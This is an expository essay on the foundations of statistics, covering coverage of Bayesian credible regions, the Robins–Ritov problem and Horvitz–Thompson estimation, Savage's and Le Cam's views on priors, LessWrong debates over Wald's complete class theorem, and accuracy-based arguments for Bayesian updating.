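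This is consistent with the earlier result that coverage averaged over the prior is 95%. That average is taken over all curves at one sample size, while Cox's theorem is about a single curve as the sample size grows. At any given n, very few curves have very low coverage, but they are different curves at different n, and almost every curve is among them at some n.

The theorem's "eventually" can mean an extremely large sample. For the prior with Brownian slopes, Cox's normal approximations imply that about 58% of curves have coverage above 95% in large samples. Coverage is about 93% for a curve whose bias is one standard deviation above average, 89% at two standard deviations, and below 50% only beyond seven. The excess grows very slowly, like √(log log n), so a typical curve would first reach seven standard deviations at a sample size with more than a billion digits. If the curve really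 comes from the prior, the theorem does not matter in practice. Rougher curves are a much more serious problem, because their bias can far exceed the average at ordinary sample sizes.

### Results that restore coverage

One remedy is to enlarge the region. In large samples, the squared distance varies little relative to its size, so multiplying the radius by any fixed factor above 1 makes coverage approach 100% for almost every curve drawn from the prior.

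Another remedy is to use a prior whose curves are rougher than the true one. The bias is much smaller than the region allows for, and coverage again approaches 100%. With Brownian slopes, for example, the squared distance from a much smoother true curve is only about 75% of what the posterior predicts. But the statistician has to know how rough the true curve could be, and the region is larger than necessary.

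Statisticians often prefer to estimate the right amount of smoothing from the data. This fails for curves that look smooth at the scale the data can resolve but are rough at a finer scale, so theorems that guarantee coverage exclude them. One such theorem uses the polished tails condition, which treats the curve as a sum of waves of increasing frequency. Beyond any given frequency, the total squared size of all the waves must be at most a fixed multiple of the total for those just beyond it. Enlarged credible regions have good coverage for curves that meet this condition. Typical Gaussian priors give these curves probability 1, but the data cannot confirm that the true curve is one of them.

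Restricting a function's shape can make credible intervals cover the true value too often rather than too rarely. Chakraborty and Ghosal (2021), in *Coverage of Credible Intervals in Nonparametric Monotone Regression*, estimated the value of an increasing function at one point. They drew step functions from a posterior and replaced each draw with an increasing function close to it. In large samples, the coverage of the resulting intervals can be higher than the stated level, and starting from a slightly lower credibility level corrects this.

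### The Robins–Ritov problem

In 1997 James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published a problem in which these difficulties remain even when estimating a single number, such as an average.

Suppose researchers want to know the proportion ψ of a population that has some medical condition, and the test for it is expensive. They record many covariates X for each of n people, then test each person with a probability π(X) that they choose, which is always at least some δ > 0. Let R be 1 if they test the person and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the person has the condition and 0 if not. The researchers see Y only when R is 1. Write μ(x) for the proportion with the condition among people with covariates x. Who gets tested depends only on X and chance, so R and Y are independent given X. Robins and Wasserman (2012), in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, suggest imagining 100,000 covariates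 and 1,000 people.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate weights each positive result by the inverse of the person's probability of being tested:

ψ̂ = (1/n) Σ RᵢYᵢ/π(Xᵢ).

Someone with a 10% chance of a test counts for ten people, to make up for the nine similar people whom the researchers would typically leave out. The estimate is unbiased because

E[RY/π(X) | X] = π(X)μ(X)/π(X) = μ(X),

and the average of μ(X) over the population is ψ. Since R and Y are each 0 or 1, squaring them changes nothing, so the average of (RY/π(X))² is the average of μ(X)/π(X). Therefore

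Var(ψ̂) = (E[μ(X)/π(X)] − ψ²)/n ≤ (ψ/δ − ψ²)/n.

This bound holds however complicated μ is and however many covariates there are. Robins and Wasserman also give a 95% confidence interval that is valid at every sample size, although it can be wide. With 1,000 people, it extends 0.09 either side of the estimate if δ is 0.5, and 0.43 if δ is 0.1. They acknowledge that the simple estimate can exceed 1 and be very inefficient, and recommend improved versions that also use the covariates.

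### Why the posterior ignores the testing probabilities

The likelihood for all n people is

∏ π(Xᵢ)^Rᵢ (1 − π(Xᵢ))^(1−Rᵢ) × ∏ μ(Xᵢ)^(RᵢYᵢ) (1 − μ(Xᵢ))^(Rᵢ(1−Yᵢ)).

The researchers know π, so the first product is a constant and cancels from the posterior. The second product involves only the people they tested. If the prior for μ does not depend on π either, the posterior is the same whatever π was.

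Suppose that half the population has π = 0.1 and half has π = 0.9, in a complicated pattern across the covariates. The condition affects 20% of the first half and 80% of the second, so ψ is 50%. About 90% of the people tested come from the second half, so about 74% of the tests are positive. Suppose also that a statistician's prior treats the values of μ as unrelated to π and drawn independently from a distribution with an unknown mean. The Bayes estimate is then approximately the average among the people tested, as *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (Ritov, 2025) explains for a similar problem. With 1,000 people, the 95% credible interval runs from about 70% to 78%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

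If the prior fixes the mean of μ in advance, say at 50%, the data barely matter. By the law of large numbers, such a prior puts almost all its probability on ψ being very close to 50% before anyone takes a test.

Robins and Ritov proved that no estimate that ignores π can be uniformly consistent. An estimate is uniformly consistent if, for any margin of error, some sample size makes it accurate to within that margin with high probability for every possible μ and π at once. Ritov and colleagues give a short proof with one covariate between 0 and 1. Divide the range into so many small intervals that two people almost never fall in the same one. In each interval, let π be 3/4 on one half and 1/4 on the other, with the order chosen at random. Now compare two cases:

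| | μ is 5/8 everywhere | μ equals π everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people tested | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of tests that are positive | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| True value of ψ | 5/8 | 1/2 |

In the second case, three quarters of the people tested have π = 3/4 and one quarter have π = 1/4, so the share of positive tests is 9/16 + 1/16 = 5/8. Nobody can tell the two cases apart without knowing π, so no estimate that ignores π can be close to ψ in both. A larger sample doesn't help, because the intervals can be made even smaller. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate uses π and is right on average in both cases.

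*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) concludes more broadly that any method obeying the likelihood principle must fail in this way. Under this principle, the data should affect conclusions only through the likelihood, which here does not depend on π once π is known. Both maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference with independent priors for μ and π obey the principle.

### Is independence a reasonable belief?

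A Bayesian can reply that the estimate is still optimal under the prior, which makes the troublesome combinations of μ and π extremely improbable. Ritov and colleagues agree that this reply is consistent. They also prove that if a uniformly accurate estimate exists, the posterior is accurate at the same rate on a set of parameter values with prior probability 1.

The independent prior assumes too much. The average among the people tested differs from ψ by the covariance of π(X) and μ(X) divided by the mean of π(X), which is 0.12/0.5 = 24 percentage points in the example. With a million types of people, a prior that draws each μ independently of π puts practically all its probability on a difference below 0.1 points, which is more precise than most people would mean by calling π and μ "unrelated".

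Ritov and colleagues ran a simulation in which the unknown means were correlated by accident with the number of measurements of each. The means were the brightness values of the pixels in one picture, and the number of measurements of each pixel was proportional to its brightness in an unrelated picture of a spine. The prior treated the means as independent normal variables with the correct overall mean and variance. In 500 simulations, the root-mean-square error for the sum of the means was 0.05 for the Bayes estimate and 0.009 for the maximum-likelihood estimate, and the difference was almost entirely due to bias. When every pixel had the same number of measurements, the errors were 0.0071 for the Bayes estimate and 0.0072 for the maximum-likelihood estimate.

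The problem in the medical example also disappears when everyone is equally likely to be tested. Robins and Wasserman cite a 1969 result by Ericson showing that, when π is 1/2 for everyone, a suitable prior that is symmetric across people gives a posterior as accurate as the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

### Sims's answers and "frequentist pursuit"

The economist Christopher Sims defended the Bayesian approach. According to Robins and Wasserman, Sims's first proposal was to calculate Z = RY/π(X) for each person, discard the original data and build a Bayesian model for Z. The posterior for ψ then closely follows the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Robins and Wasserman object that it is odd for a Bayesian to throw away data. Using Z also brings π back into the analysis after Bayes's theorem had removed it.

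Sims also pointed out that the data change the posterior so little because the prior allows μ to jump arbitrarily between neighbouring values of x. Under a prior for smooth functions, each test would also give information about similar people. Robins and Wasserman accept this for a few covariates, and note that Sims was discussing a version of the problem that was not high-dimensional. But splitting each of just 20 covariates into "high" and "low" gives more than a million types of people. With 100,000 covariates, we would have to assume μ is so smooth that the assumption could cause a large bias.

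A third approach is to make the prior depend on π. Ritov and colleagues give an example for a population divided into many small groups. The prior mean of μ in group i is

pᵢ = exp(τ/πᵢ)/(1 + exp(τ/πᵢ)),

where τ is an unknown number that the data determine. The maximum-likelihood value of τ makes the sum of (Yᵢ − pᵢ)/πᵢ over the people tested equal to zero. The weighted average of the fitted values then equals the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, and the Bayes estimate of ψ is close to both.

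This prior works for ψ but can fail for other questions. In the medical example, the only value of τ that gives the right overall average is 0, which makes the fitted rate 50% in both halves of the population. The table shows roughly what each method gives in large samples, including a fourth method that lets the rate differ freely between people with π = 0.1 and people with π = 0.9.

| Method | Whole population | People with π = 0.1 | People with π = 0.9 |
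|---|---|---|---|
| True proportion | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Prior independent of π | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Prior based on 1/π | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Separate rate for each value of π | 50% | 20% | 80% |

Robins and Wasserman use the term "frequentist pursuit" for adjusting a Bayesian analysis until it has good frequentist properties. They write, "There is nothing wrong with it, but why bother?" Ritov (2025) adds that such priors do not represent beliefs, because they change with the quantity being estimated. Ritov and colleagues had proved that, under certain conditions, there is always a prior that brings the worst-case risk as close as we like to the minimum. But that prior may depend on the loss and on π, like the minimax priors from Wald's theory.

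The charge of copying is fair for the prior based on 1/π, whose formula makes sense only to someone who already knows the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. It is less convincing for the prior with separate rates. With 1,000 people and uniform priors for the two rates, the posterior standard deviation of ψ is about 3.0 percentage points, slightly below the Horvitz–Thompson estimate's 3.5. The prior is also easy to believe, since researchers may well have tested more of the people they expected to have the condition. If π takes many values, the statistician has to assume that the rate changes smoothly with π, but that function has one variable instead of 100,000. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate does not require this assumption.

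Robins and Ritov anticipated the point about the researchers' expectations. They argued that a Bayesian could ask the researchers for their opinions about μ, after which learning π would add nothing, so the priors should be independent. Ritov and colleagues give the example of a university that uses everything it knows about its students to design a survey of their academic interests. A statistician then uses the survey to find out how many students are firstborn. Learning the sampling probabilities would give the statistician no reason to change their opinion about who is firstborn.

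That argument works against a Bayesian who has a complete prior for μ. Someone unsure whether π and μ are correlated can reasonably use a prior that allows the correlation to be estimated from the data. But they single out this correlation from all those in 100,000 covariates because it would bias the estimate of ψ, and that reason comes from studying how the estimate performs over repeated samples.

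### Bayesian causal inference since 2020

The same mathematics applies to the effects of treatments. Let R be 1 if a patient receives a drug, and let Y be the outcome the patient would have with the drug, which researchers see only if the patient receives it. Statisticians call the probability of treatment, π(X), the propensity score. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) uses the Robins–Ritov theorem to argue for randomised trials. Researchers set π in such a trial, so an unbiased estimate of the mean of Y is always available. In an observational study, they usually have to estimate π. Robins and Ritov proved that no estimate of the mean, Bayesian or not, is then uniformly consistent if both π and μ can be arbitrarily complicated.

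Recent Bayesian methods therefore assume some smoothness and use an estimate of the propensity score, π̂. In 2020 Kolyan Ray and Aad van der Vaart proved a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for ψ under ordinary Gaussian process priors with smoothness conditions. They also showed that the same result holds under weaker conditions when the prior depends on π̂.

*Robust Semiparametric Inference for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2025) leaves the prior for μ alone and corrects the posterior afterwards. Bayesian additive regression trees model a function as the sum of many small decision trees. For each function m drawn from their posterior, the method calculates a randomly weighted average of

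m(X) + R(Y − m(X))/π̂(X)

over the people in the study. The second term uses the prediction errors for the treated patients to correct the average prediction. For a fixed m and π̂, the remaining bias is the average of

(μ(X) − m(X)) (π(X)/π̂(X) − 1),

which is zero if either m or π̂ is exactly right, and small if both are fairly accurate. When π is known, a good m also improves on the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. In the medical example, using the true μ as m would reduce the standard deviation from 3.5 to 3.1 percentage points.

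The paper calls the corrected distribution a "modular approximation" to a conventional posterior, because π̂ comes from a separate step. It also mentions that the propensity score could instead be given its own independent prior, and the resulting uncertainty carried through the correction. That uncertainty would affect ψ because the correction uses the propensity score directly, whereas it would have no effect under an ordinary posterior with independent priors.

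## The dispute over what the optimality results justify, 1954 to the present

Wald used priors to prove theorems but doubted that anyone could meaningfully express prior confidence in numbers. In 1954 Leonard Savage argued that a rational person's choices imply such numbers. Statisticians and philosophers still disagree about whether Savage was right and how much Wald's theorems add to the case for Bayesian inference.

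### From choices to beliefs

Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, describes Savage's project as an attempt to teach statisticians to behave like rational economic agents. Savage considered a person who must choose between acts without knowing the true state of the world. An act assigns a consequence to every state. Accepting a batch of parts, for example, brings a profit if the batch is good and a loss if it is bad. Savage assumed that the person can rank all possible acts, including imaginary ones, and that the ranking obeys certain axioms. Le Cam (1977), in *A Note on Metastatistics*, restates them. The most important are:

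- States in which two acts have the same consequence do not affect the choice between them.
- The person ranks consequences in the same order whatever event occurs.
- The size of the prize does not affect which of two events the person prefers to bet on.
- If the person prefers one act to another, we can divide the states so finely that changing an act on any one piece leaves the preference intact.

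Savage proved that a person whose preferences satisfy his axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability distribution over the states of the world. To find the person's probability of rain, we can offer a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if twenty coin tosses produce one of the sequences on a list. We then lengthen the list until the person switches to the coins.

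Savage's theorem seems to supply what Wald's theorem lacked. It separates the prior from the utility, whereas Rubin's axioms determined only their product. The separation is possible because the theorem gives each consequence the same utility in every state. If a prize were worth twice as much to someone on a rainy day, their preference for betting on rain would no longer show how likely they think rain is.

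Le Cam thought this assumption often fails. Someone deciding whether to pay into a retirement fund can't value a house in the countryside independently of being alive to enjoy it. In Savage's own example, a cook making an omelette must decide what to do with a sixth egg that may be rotten. Savage lists two states, six consequences and three acts. But the theorem requires the cook to rank all 36 ways of assigning consequences to states, including one in which a rotten egg produces a six-egg omelette.

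Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility, part 4*, is more sympathetic to Savage but makes the same complaint. He suggests a practical way round it: before using a prize to measure a probability, we can ask whether the person wants it equally in all the relevant states. Most people would value $10,000 about as much whether or not humans reach Mars by 2100, so their choice between bets can reveal how likely they think a landing is. This works for many everyday questions, but it relies on the person's judgement that the prize is worth the same either way, which we cannot confirm from the choices alone.

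Savage also promised in 1954 to justify the popular frequentist methods in terms of personal probability. The second half of his book examined them and found no justification, as he acknowledged in the preface to the later edition. By then he considered minimax rules, tolerance intervals and almost all tests based on tail areas ill-founded, and thought they could succeed only by accident and approximately. He still respected the frequentists' general theory, in which admissibility is an objective constraint and the choice among admissible procedures is subjective.

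Giocoli calls Savage's statistical project a fiasco, although economists later adopted Savage's theory as their standard account of rational choice. Many of the methods Savage rejected are Bayes procedures for some prior, as the binomial minimax estimate is. He did not think this justified them, because he wanted the prior to be someone's opinion.

### Le Cam's objections

Le Cam had helped prove the general complete class theorems and thought Savage's theorem beautiful. He compared Bayesian theory to the kinetic theory of gases, which is attractive and useful, but no physicist would use it to choose the beams for a house.

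His sharpest point is that Wald's theorem has a minimax counterpart. Every admissible procedure is a Bayes procedure in the finite case, but every admissible procedure is also minimax in a modified sense, because it minimizes the largest amount by which risk exceeds some target f(θ). To prove this, let r(θ) be the procedure's risk function and set f(θ) = r(θ) − 1. The procedure's risk then exceeds the target by exactly 1 at every θ. If another procedure's largest excess were less than 1, its risk would be below r(θ) at every θ, so it would dominate the original, which is impossible because the original is admissible.

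In the batch example, trusting the test has risks of 2 and 4, so it is the best procedure for someone aiming at risks of 1 and 3. Le Cam remarks that nobody has taken this result as an argument for the minimax principle, so it is unclear why the other theorem should be an argument for having a prior.

A Bayesian can answer that a prior carries over from one decision to the next, while a statistician has to invent a target for each problem. This is true for someone who keeps the same prior, but Wald's theorem doesn't require that, and the minimax priors change with the loss and the sample size. The answer therefore relies on Savage's axioms about choices across many problems, which need their own defence.

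Le Cam also doubted that people must use a prior even when it is known. Suppose a random process with a known distribution has selected θ, and two people now disagree about its value. Because θ is now fixed, they may agree to settle the matter with a procedure that ignores the distribution. Le Cam accepted that using the distribution may have advantages if the same problem keeps coming up. The objection seems weak for a single decision with a definite loss, since ignoring the distribution raises the expected loss. It is stronger when the two people want a test that neither can dismiss as favouring the other's view.

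Other objections concern what a probability distribution leaves out. Suppose two people report the same distribution for a coin's chance of heads, θ, with a density proportional to θ¹⁰⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰⁰. One started with a uniform prior and saw 100 heads in 200 tosses, while the other has never seen the coin tossed. A Bayesian can report the prior and the data separately, but Le Cam regarded that as an admission that the distribution does not contain all the relevant evidence. As long as both people trust the model of independent tosses, they should respond identically to the next toss. The missing information matters when they have to persuade someone else or when the model comes into question.

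A probability of one half also doesn't show why someone is uncertain. They may be considering a fair coin, or a question to which they have given no thought. Le Cam asks for the probabilities that Eudoxus had bigger feet than Euclid, that a fair coin lands tails, and that a certain very distant digit of π is 7. Pure logic could settle the last of these, but the theory treats all three in the same way.

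Le Cam also compared someone assigning personal probabilities to a shopkeeper who assigns weights to goods by lifting them in pairs. If the comparisons are consistent enough, they determine a weight for every item. Yet 10,000 peas may feel identical in pairs even though two heaps of 5,000 differ in weight. The shopkeeper can check his weights on a scale, but Le Cam saw no comparable check on opinions. Savage's axioms require only consistency, so judgements that satisfy them can still be wrong.

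Le Cam proved that if someone's preferences between events fit no probability distribution, a challenger can construct bets on which that person loses whatever happens. But he thought this result had little bearing on statistics. Statisticians seldom have to compare all possible events, and the few comparisons they do make usually fit many different distributions.

### Performance at every θ or at the true one

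Spanos objects to an earlier step in the argument for Bayesian inference, the use of risk functions to judge procedures. A risk function describes performance at every possible θ, but only one value, θ*, produced the data. For Spanos, frequentist inference aims to find θ*, and performance at other values is irrelevant. Spanos sides with R. A. Fisher, who complained in 1955 that Wald's framework had turned scientific tests into something like the inspection of goods.

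Spanos would replace admissibility with consistency as the minimum requirement for an estimate. An estimate that is always 7,405,926, whatever the data, is admissible under squared error, just like the estimate that is always 3. Yet the median of a normal sample, a sensible estimate, is inadmissible because the sample mean has lower risk. Requiring consistency would rule out constant estimates, since they do not approach the truth as data accumulate.

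The distinction between every θ and the true value, θ*, is less clear than Spanos suggests, because nobody knows θ* when choosing a procedure. An estimator that always reports 7,405,926 would be unbiased at θ* if θ* were 7,405,926. To rule it out, we have to ask how it would perform if θ* were something else. A useful guarantee about θ* therefore has to hold for every value θ* might take, as the usual 95% coverage guarantee does.

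Consistency is not a sufficient safeguard either, because an estimator that equals 7,405,926 for samples of up to a billion observations and the sample mean for larger samples is consistent. Spanos also suggests that the sample median would be optimal under absolute error. This is wrong for normal data, where the sample mean has a lower expected error under absolute error too. In large samples, the median's variance is about 57% higher than the mean's. The rule that absolute error favours a median refers to the median of the posterior distribution, which equals the sample mean under a flat prior.

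Spanos's case against Stein's result is stronger, because that result matters little to someone who wants to learn one particular mean. But he is objecting to adding up the errors across means, and a frequentist can choose a different loss and still use risk functions.

### Which Bayes procedure?

The same questions came up again on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members often treat Bayesian reasoning as the standard of rationality. In two posts called *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive?*, Yanofsky, writing as Cyan, concludes that a rational decision-maker cannot be perfectly calibrated in every case. The argument combines Wald's theorem with the fact that credible intervals have exact coverage only in special cases.

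However, Müller and Norets showed that a prior can often match coverage at a single level. A prior generally cannot give exact coverage at every level and for every quantity at once. A rational person may not need that much, because any posterior is calibrated on average over its own prior.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, criticized the use of Wald's theorem in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. The theorem shows that for any procedure we already have, some Bayes procedure is at least as good, but it gives no method for finding a good procedure. Steinhardt compares Bayes procedures to local optima, the tops of hills of different heights, and would rather be near the top of the highest hill than exactly on top of a low one.

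The comparison is slightly misleading because undominated procedures, unlike heights, have no common scale. In the batch example, we can't rank always accepting against trusting the test until someone supplies a criterion. Steinhardt's point still holds, because frequentists offer criteria such as minimax that pick out a procedure, while "use some prior" does not. But the procedure a criterion picks out can still be a bad one, like the minimax estimate of a probability from 10,000 trials.

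Steinhardt's main example is online learning, in which a method makes a series of predictions and receives feedback after each. Suppose that N advisers each recommend a bet before every horse race, and that the loss on a race lies between 0 and 1. The bettor starts by giving all advisers equal weight. After each race, the bettor multiplies every adviser's weight by

exp(−η × adviser's loss),

where η is a small positive number, and picks the next adviser at random in proportion to the weights. A standard theorem shows that, for a suitable η, the bettor's expected total loss over T races exceeds the best adviser's by at most

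√(T ln N / 2).

With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, the difference is at most 0.032 per race. This bound holds however the races turn out, even if they are correlated or an opponent fixes them.

The formula closely resembles Bayes's theorem, with exp(−η × loss) in place of the likelihood. Steinhardt notes that when the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, the strategy is ordinary Bayesian updating. The strategy is frequentist because of its guarantee, which holds even if nobody believes any adviser is right, although it is of little use if all of them are bad. The starting weights still act as a prior, because an adviser who starts with less weight takes longer to influence the bets.

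Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with LessWrong's view of Bayes, replied briefly that Steinhardt had missed the point. He wrote that Bayesianism is a background theory of knowledge, not a toolbox of algorithms, and that "when a frequentist algorithm works, there's supposed to be a Bayesian explanation" of its success. On this view, it doesn't matter that a frequentist found the algorithm first.

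The online learning rule gives this reply some support, since its success has something to do with updating. But an explanation that allows any prior explains very little, because even always reporting 3 is optimal under some prior. A Bayesian explanation is informative only if the prior reflects something true about the problem, and then much of the procedure's success comes from that information. The Robins–Ritov problem is a harder case for Yudkowsky, because the simple weighted estimate works there without any assumption about the unknown function.

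### Two sympathetic accounts

In *Complete Class*, Abram Demski defends Wald's theorem as a better foundation than arguments about bets. Betting arguments show that an inconsistent person would lose money to a clever opponent, but most decisions involve no such opponent. Wald's theorem instead concerns dominated policies. Someone with a dominated policy could switch to a better one without losing anything in any possible world, so we can criticise the policy by offering help.

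Demski also tries to remove the probabilities that the theorem assumes. We can treat each combination of temperature and thermometer reading as a separate world, instead of saying that the thermometer is accurate with a certain probability. Each world then determines its own reading, so the only weights left are those on the worlds.

This simplifies the starting point but weakens the conclusion. In Wald's version, the thermometer's known accuracy links the weights a person uses after different readings. That link disappears when every combination of temperature and reading is a separate world. A person can then act as if it were freezing after a reading of 30 degrees, and as if it were hot after a reading of 0, and still follow an undominated policy. Ordinary learning from a thermometer therefore has to come from the choice of prior. Demski accepts that the theorem supports only the use of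 "some" prior and that other considerations must narrow the choice. He also restricts the argument to finite problems, because the justification is weaker for infinite ones.

Carlsmith illustrates the gap with a farming example in which apples are worth 1 each and carrots are worth nothing. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples. On a weird farm, planting apples yields only carrots, while planting carrots yields five apples.

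| Policy | Value on a normal farm | Value on a weird farm | Expected value if a normal farm is 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant apples | 10 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Plant carrots | 0 | 5 | 0.05 |

A farmer who is 99% sure that the farm is normal should plant apples. But planting carrots is also undominated, since nothing else does as well on a weird farm. It is a Bayes policy for anyone who thinks a weird farm is at least twice as likely as a normal one. Wald's theorem therefore does not rule out acting against one's own clear beliefs. It shows only that some set of beliefs would have made the action sensible. This is a serious problem for the claim that the theorem justifies reasoning from one's own prior.

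With enough possible worlds, almost any policy is undominated. Carlsmith imagines someone who stabs a pencil into their own eye. In some conceivable world, gods reward exactly that action, so no other policy does as well there. He also points out that the theorem assumes a numerical utility and, because it allows randomised policies, uses expected values from the start. He still counts the theorem as a point in favour of expected utility. In small problems it rules out many bad policies, and few people would defend choosing a dominated one.

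### An ideal that methods approximate

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, another LessWrong post, argues against the claim that every good method works by approximating an ideal Bayesian who puts all available knowledge into the prior. The post describes the complete class theorem as the best argument on the Bayesian side, but argues that it does not support this ideal because the proof does not require the prior to summarise knowledge. Improper priors, which do not represent anyone's beliefs, often give admissible estimates with better frequentist properties.

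The post proposes two more basic requirements. A good reasoner should get closer to the truth as data accumulate, and intervals labelled 95% should contain the truth about 95% of the time. Suppose a programmer tests an interval method by simulating falling objects with a known gravitational constant. If the "95%" intervals contain the constant in only 1% of runs, the programmer will look for a bug. A Bayesian would reply that the proper test draws a new constant from the prior for each run. The author finds this a strange answer for an engineer who wants reliable limits for one physical constant.

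Least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, tests the two views. Its estimates are unbiased, so no proper prior makes them Bayes estimates. The author concludes that the Bayesian account is only approximate here, while the frequentist one is exact. A Bayesian commenter replies that a very wide proper prior gives practically the same answer and is more realistic. Anyone who got a fitted slope of a trillion would suspect a mistake, which suggests that they never considered all slopes equally plausible. This is a good defence of a wide prior in a simple regression, but it doesn't show that least squares works because of the prior, since the model alone is enough to make the estimates unbiased.

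Another commenter claims that only Bayesians have an answer for a coin of unknown bias, a probability of 1/2. The author derives the same number without a prior. If we must report a constant c before seeing any tosses, the largest possible squared error is the larger of c² and (1 − c)², which is smallest at c = 1/2. We therefore cannot tell from the number alone which approach a person has used.

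### Every prior favours its own procedure

Steinhardt describes Bayes optimality as a guarantee that, if the prior generated the truth, no other method does better on average. The assumption is essential because every prior has its own optimal procedure. In the normal example, a statistician whose prior has mean 0 and variance 1 expects X/2 to have an average squared error of 0.5, and expects 25.5 from a colleague who uses (X + 10)/2. The colleague, whose prior has mean 10 and variance 1, expects the reverse. Both calculations are correct, but they can't help a third person choose between the procedures.

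The same is true of calibration. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* quotes the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's observation that "each coherent forecaster is (almost) sure of his own long-run calibration". A forecaster's confidence that he is well calibrated is therefore not evidence that he is.

Samaniego and Reneau (1994), in *Toward a Reconciliation of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Point Estimation*, proposed a criterion for comparing Bayesian and frequentist estimates that avoids this circularity. They scored the estimates using a second distribution, the true prior, which the Bayesian doesn't know and so works with another. If θ is a fixed constant, the true prior puts all its weight on that constant.

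The threshold between useful and harmful priors is easy to derive when the Bayes estimate is a weighted average, as it is in the normal and binomial examples. Let U be an unbiased estimate, μ the Bayesian's prior guess, and w the weight on the data, so that

Bayes estimate = wU + (1 − w)μ.

Let r be the average squared error of U under the true prior, and let D be the average squared distance between θ and the guess μ. Because U is unbiased, the cross term vanishes, and the Bayes estimate has an average squared error of w²r + (1 − w)²D. This is below r exactly when

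D < r(1 + w)/(1 − w).

For X/2, with w = 1/2 and r = 1, the condition is θ² < 3, which gives the crossing point of √3 found at the beginning.

Suppose a coin has a 30% chance of heads and we toss it ten times. The sample proportion has an average squared error of 0.021. The table shows which guesses would give the Bayesian a smaller error, depending on how much weight the Bayesian gives the guess.

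| The guess counts for as much as | Guesses that beat the sample proportion |
|---|---|
| 2 tosses | 0 to 0.78 |
| 10 tosses | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| 40 tosses | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| Infinitely many tosses (the data have no influence) | 0.16 to 0.44 |

Bayesians get bad estimates when their prior guess is poor and they rely on it too much. With only one of these faults, they can still do well. Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, call Samaniego and Reneau's work a landmark study and report that Bayesian estimates work well in more situations than one might expect.

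This is better evidence for using a prior than each Bayes estimate's optimality under its own prior. It gives conditions under which prior information helps, judged by a standard outside the prior, and the table suggests that rough information is often enough when data are scarce. But the threshold depends on the true θ, so nobody can verify in a single problem that their prior is on the right side of it. The threshold also applies to any estimate that moves the data towards a fixed guess, whether or not the statistician believes the guess. The comparison is with one unbiased estimate under squared error, so a frequentist who already uses a better estimate may have less to gain.

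### Accuracy as a reason to update

Philosophers have used a similar optimality argument to defend Bayesian updating itself, replacing the loss from a decision with the inaccuracy of a belief. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that updating by Bayes's rule has the highest expected accuracy of any plan for responding to evidence, provided that the expectation is calculated from the person's own prior and the measure of accuracy is strictly proper. A measure is strictly proper if anyone with a given probability expects to do best by reporting exactly that probability.

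Suppose that a forecaster thinks rain has a probability of 0.7 and reports q. We count rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The expected squared error is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The expected absolute error is

0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q,

which is lowest at q = 1.

| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
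| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Squared error is strictly proper, but absolute error is not. Under absolute error, a forecaster who is 70% sure of rain minimizes expected loss by claiming to be certain of it.

The proof for updating uses the same change in the order of averaging that made it possible to find Bayes procedures. Before the evidence arrives, the person plans which probabilities qᵢ to adopt after each possible piece of evidence Eᵢ. The expected inaccuracy of the plan is

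Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) × [expected inaccuracy of qᵢ under P given Eᵢ].

We can minimise each term separately. If the measure is strictly proper, the minimum is at qᵢ = P(· | Eᵢ), which is Bayes's rule.

For example, suppose the forecaster believes that a barometer falls before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. The forecaster plans to raise the probability of rain to 0.90 if the barometer falls and lower it to 0.37 if it does not. By the forecaster's own calculation, this reduces the expected squared error from 0.21 to 0.14, and no other plan reduces it further. But if the barometer is broken and falls on half of all days whatever the weather, the plan has an expected squared error of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.21 from ignoring the barometer. Greaves and Wallace's theorem remains true because it concerns only what the forecaster expects.

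Their result also depends on the measure of accuracy. Under absolute error, the best plan is to announce certain rain if the barometer falls and certain dry weather otherwise. A critic can therefore object that requiring strict propriety assumes the conclusion, because it allows only measures under which people always expect to do best by announcing their own probability. A defender can reply that if a coin is known to land heads 70% of the time, 0.7 is plainly a reasonable probability for heads, so a measure under which we should abandon it is a bad measure of accuracy. This argument seems right against absolute error, but it leaves many strictly proper measures to choose from.

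That choice can matter when evidence is uncertain, as Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew found in 2010. Suppose someone glimpses an animal at dusk. The first column below shows their probabilities before the glimpse. The glimpse raises their probability that the animal is dark from 20% to 60%. They must now divide the 60% between a black cat and a panther.

One approach is to choose the new probabilities that have the lowest expected inaccuracy under the old ones, subject to the new total of 60%. With squared error, the new probabilities stay as close as possible to the old ones in ordinary distance, so the probability of each dark animal rises by 20 percentage points. With a logarithmic measure, both probabilities triple, which preserves their ratio. The second result is Jeffrey's rule, the standard Bayesian extension to uncertain evidence, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

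| Animal | Before | After, using squared error | After, using the logarithmic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cat | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Black cat | 19% | 39% | 57% |
| Panther | 1% | 21% | 3% |

Both measures are strictly proper, so strict propriety cannot determine which update is right. If the observer instead became certain that the animal was dark, and so counted inaccuracy only in the two remaining cases, both measures would give probabilities of 95% for the black cat and 5% for the panther.

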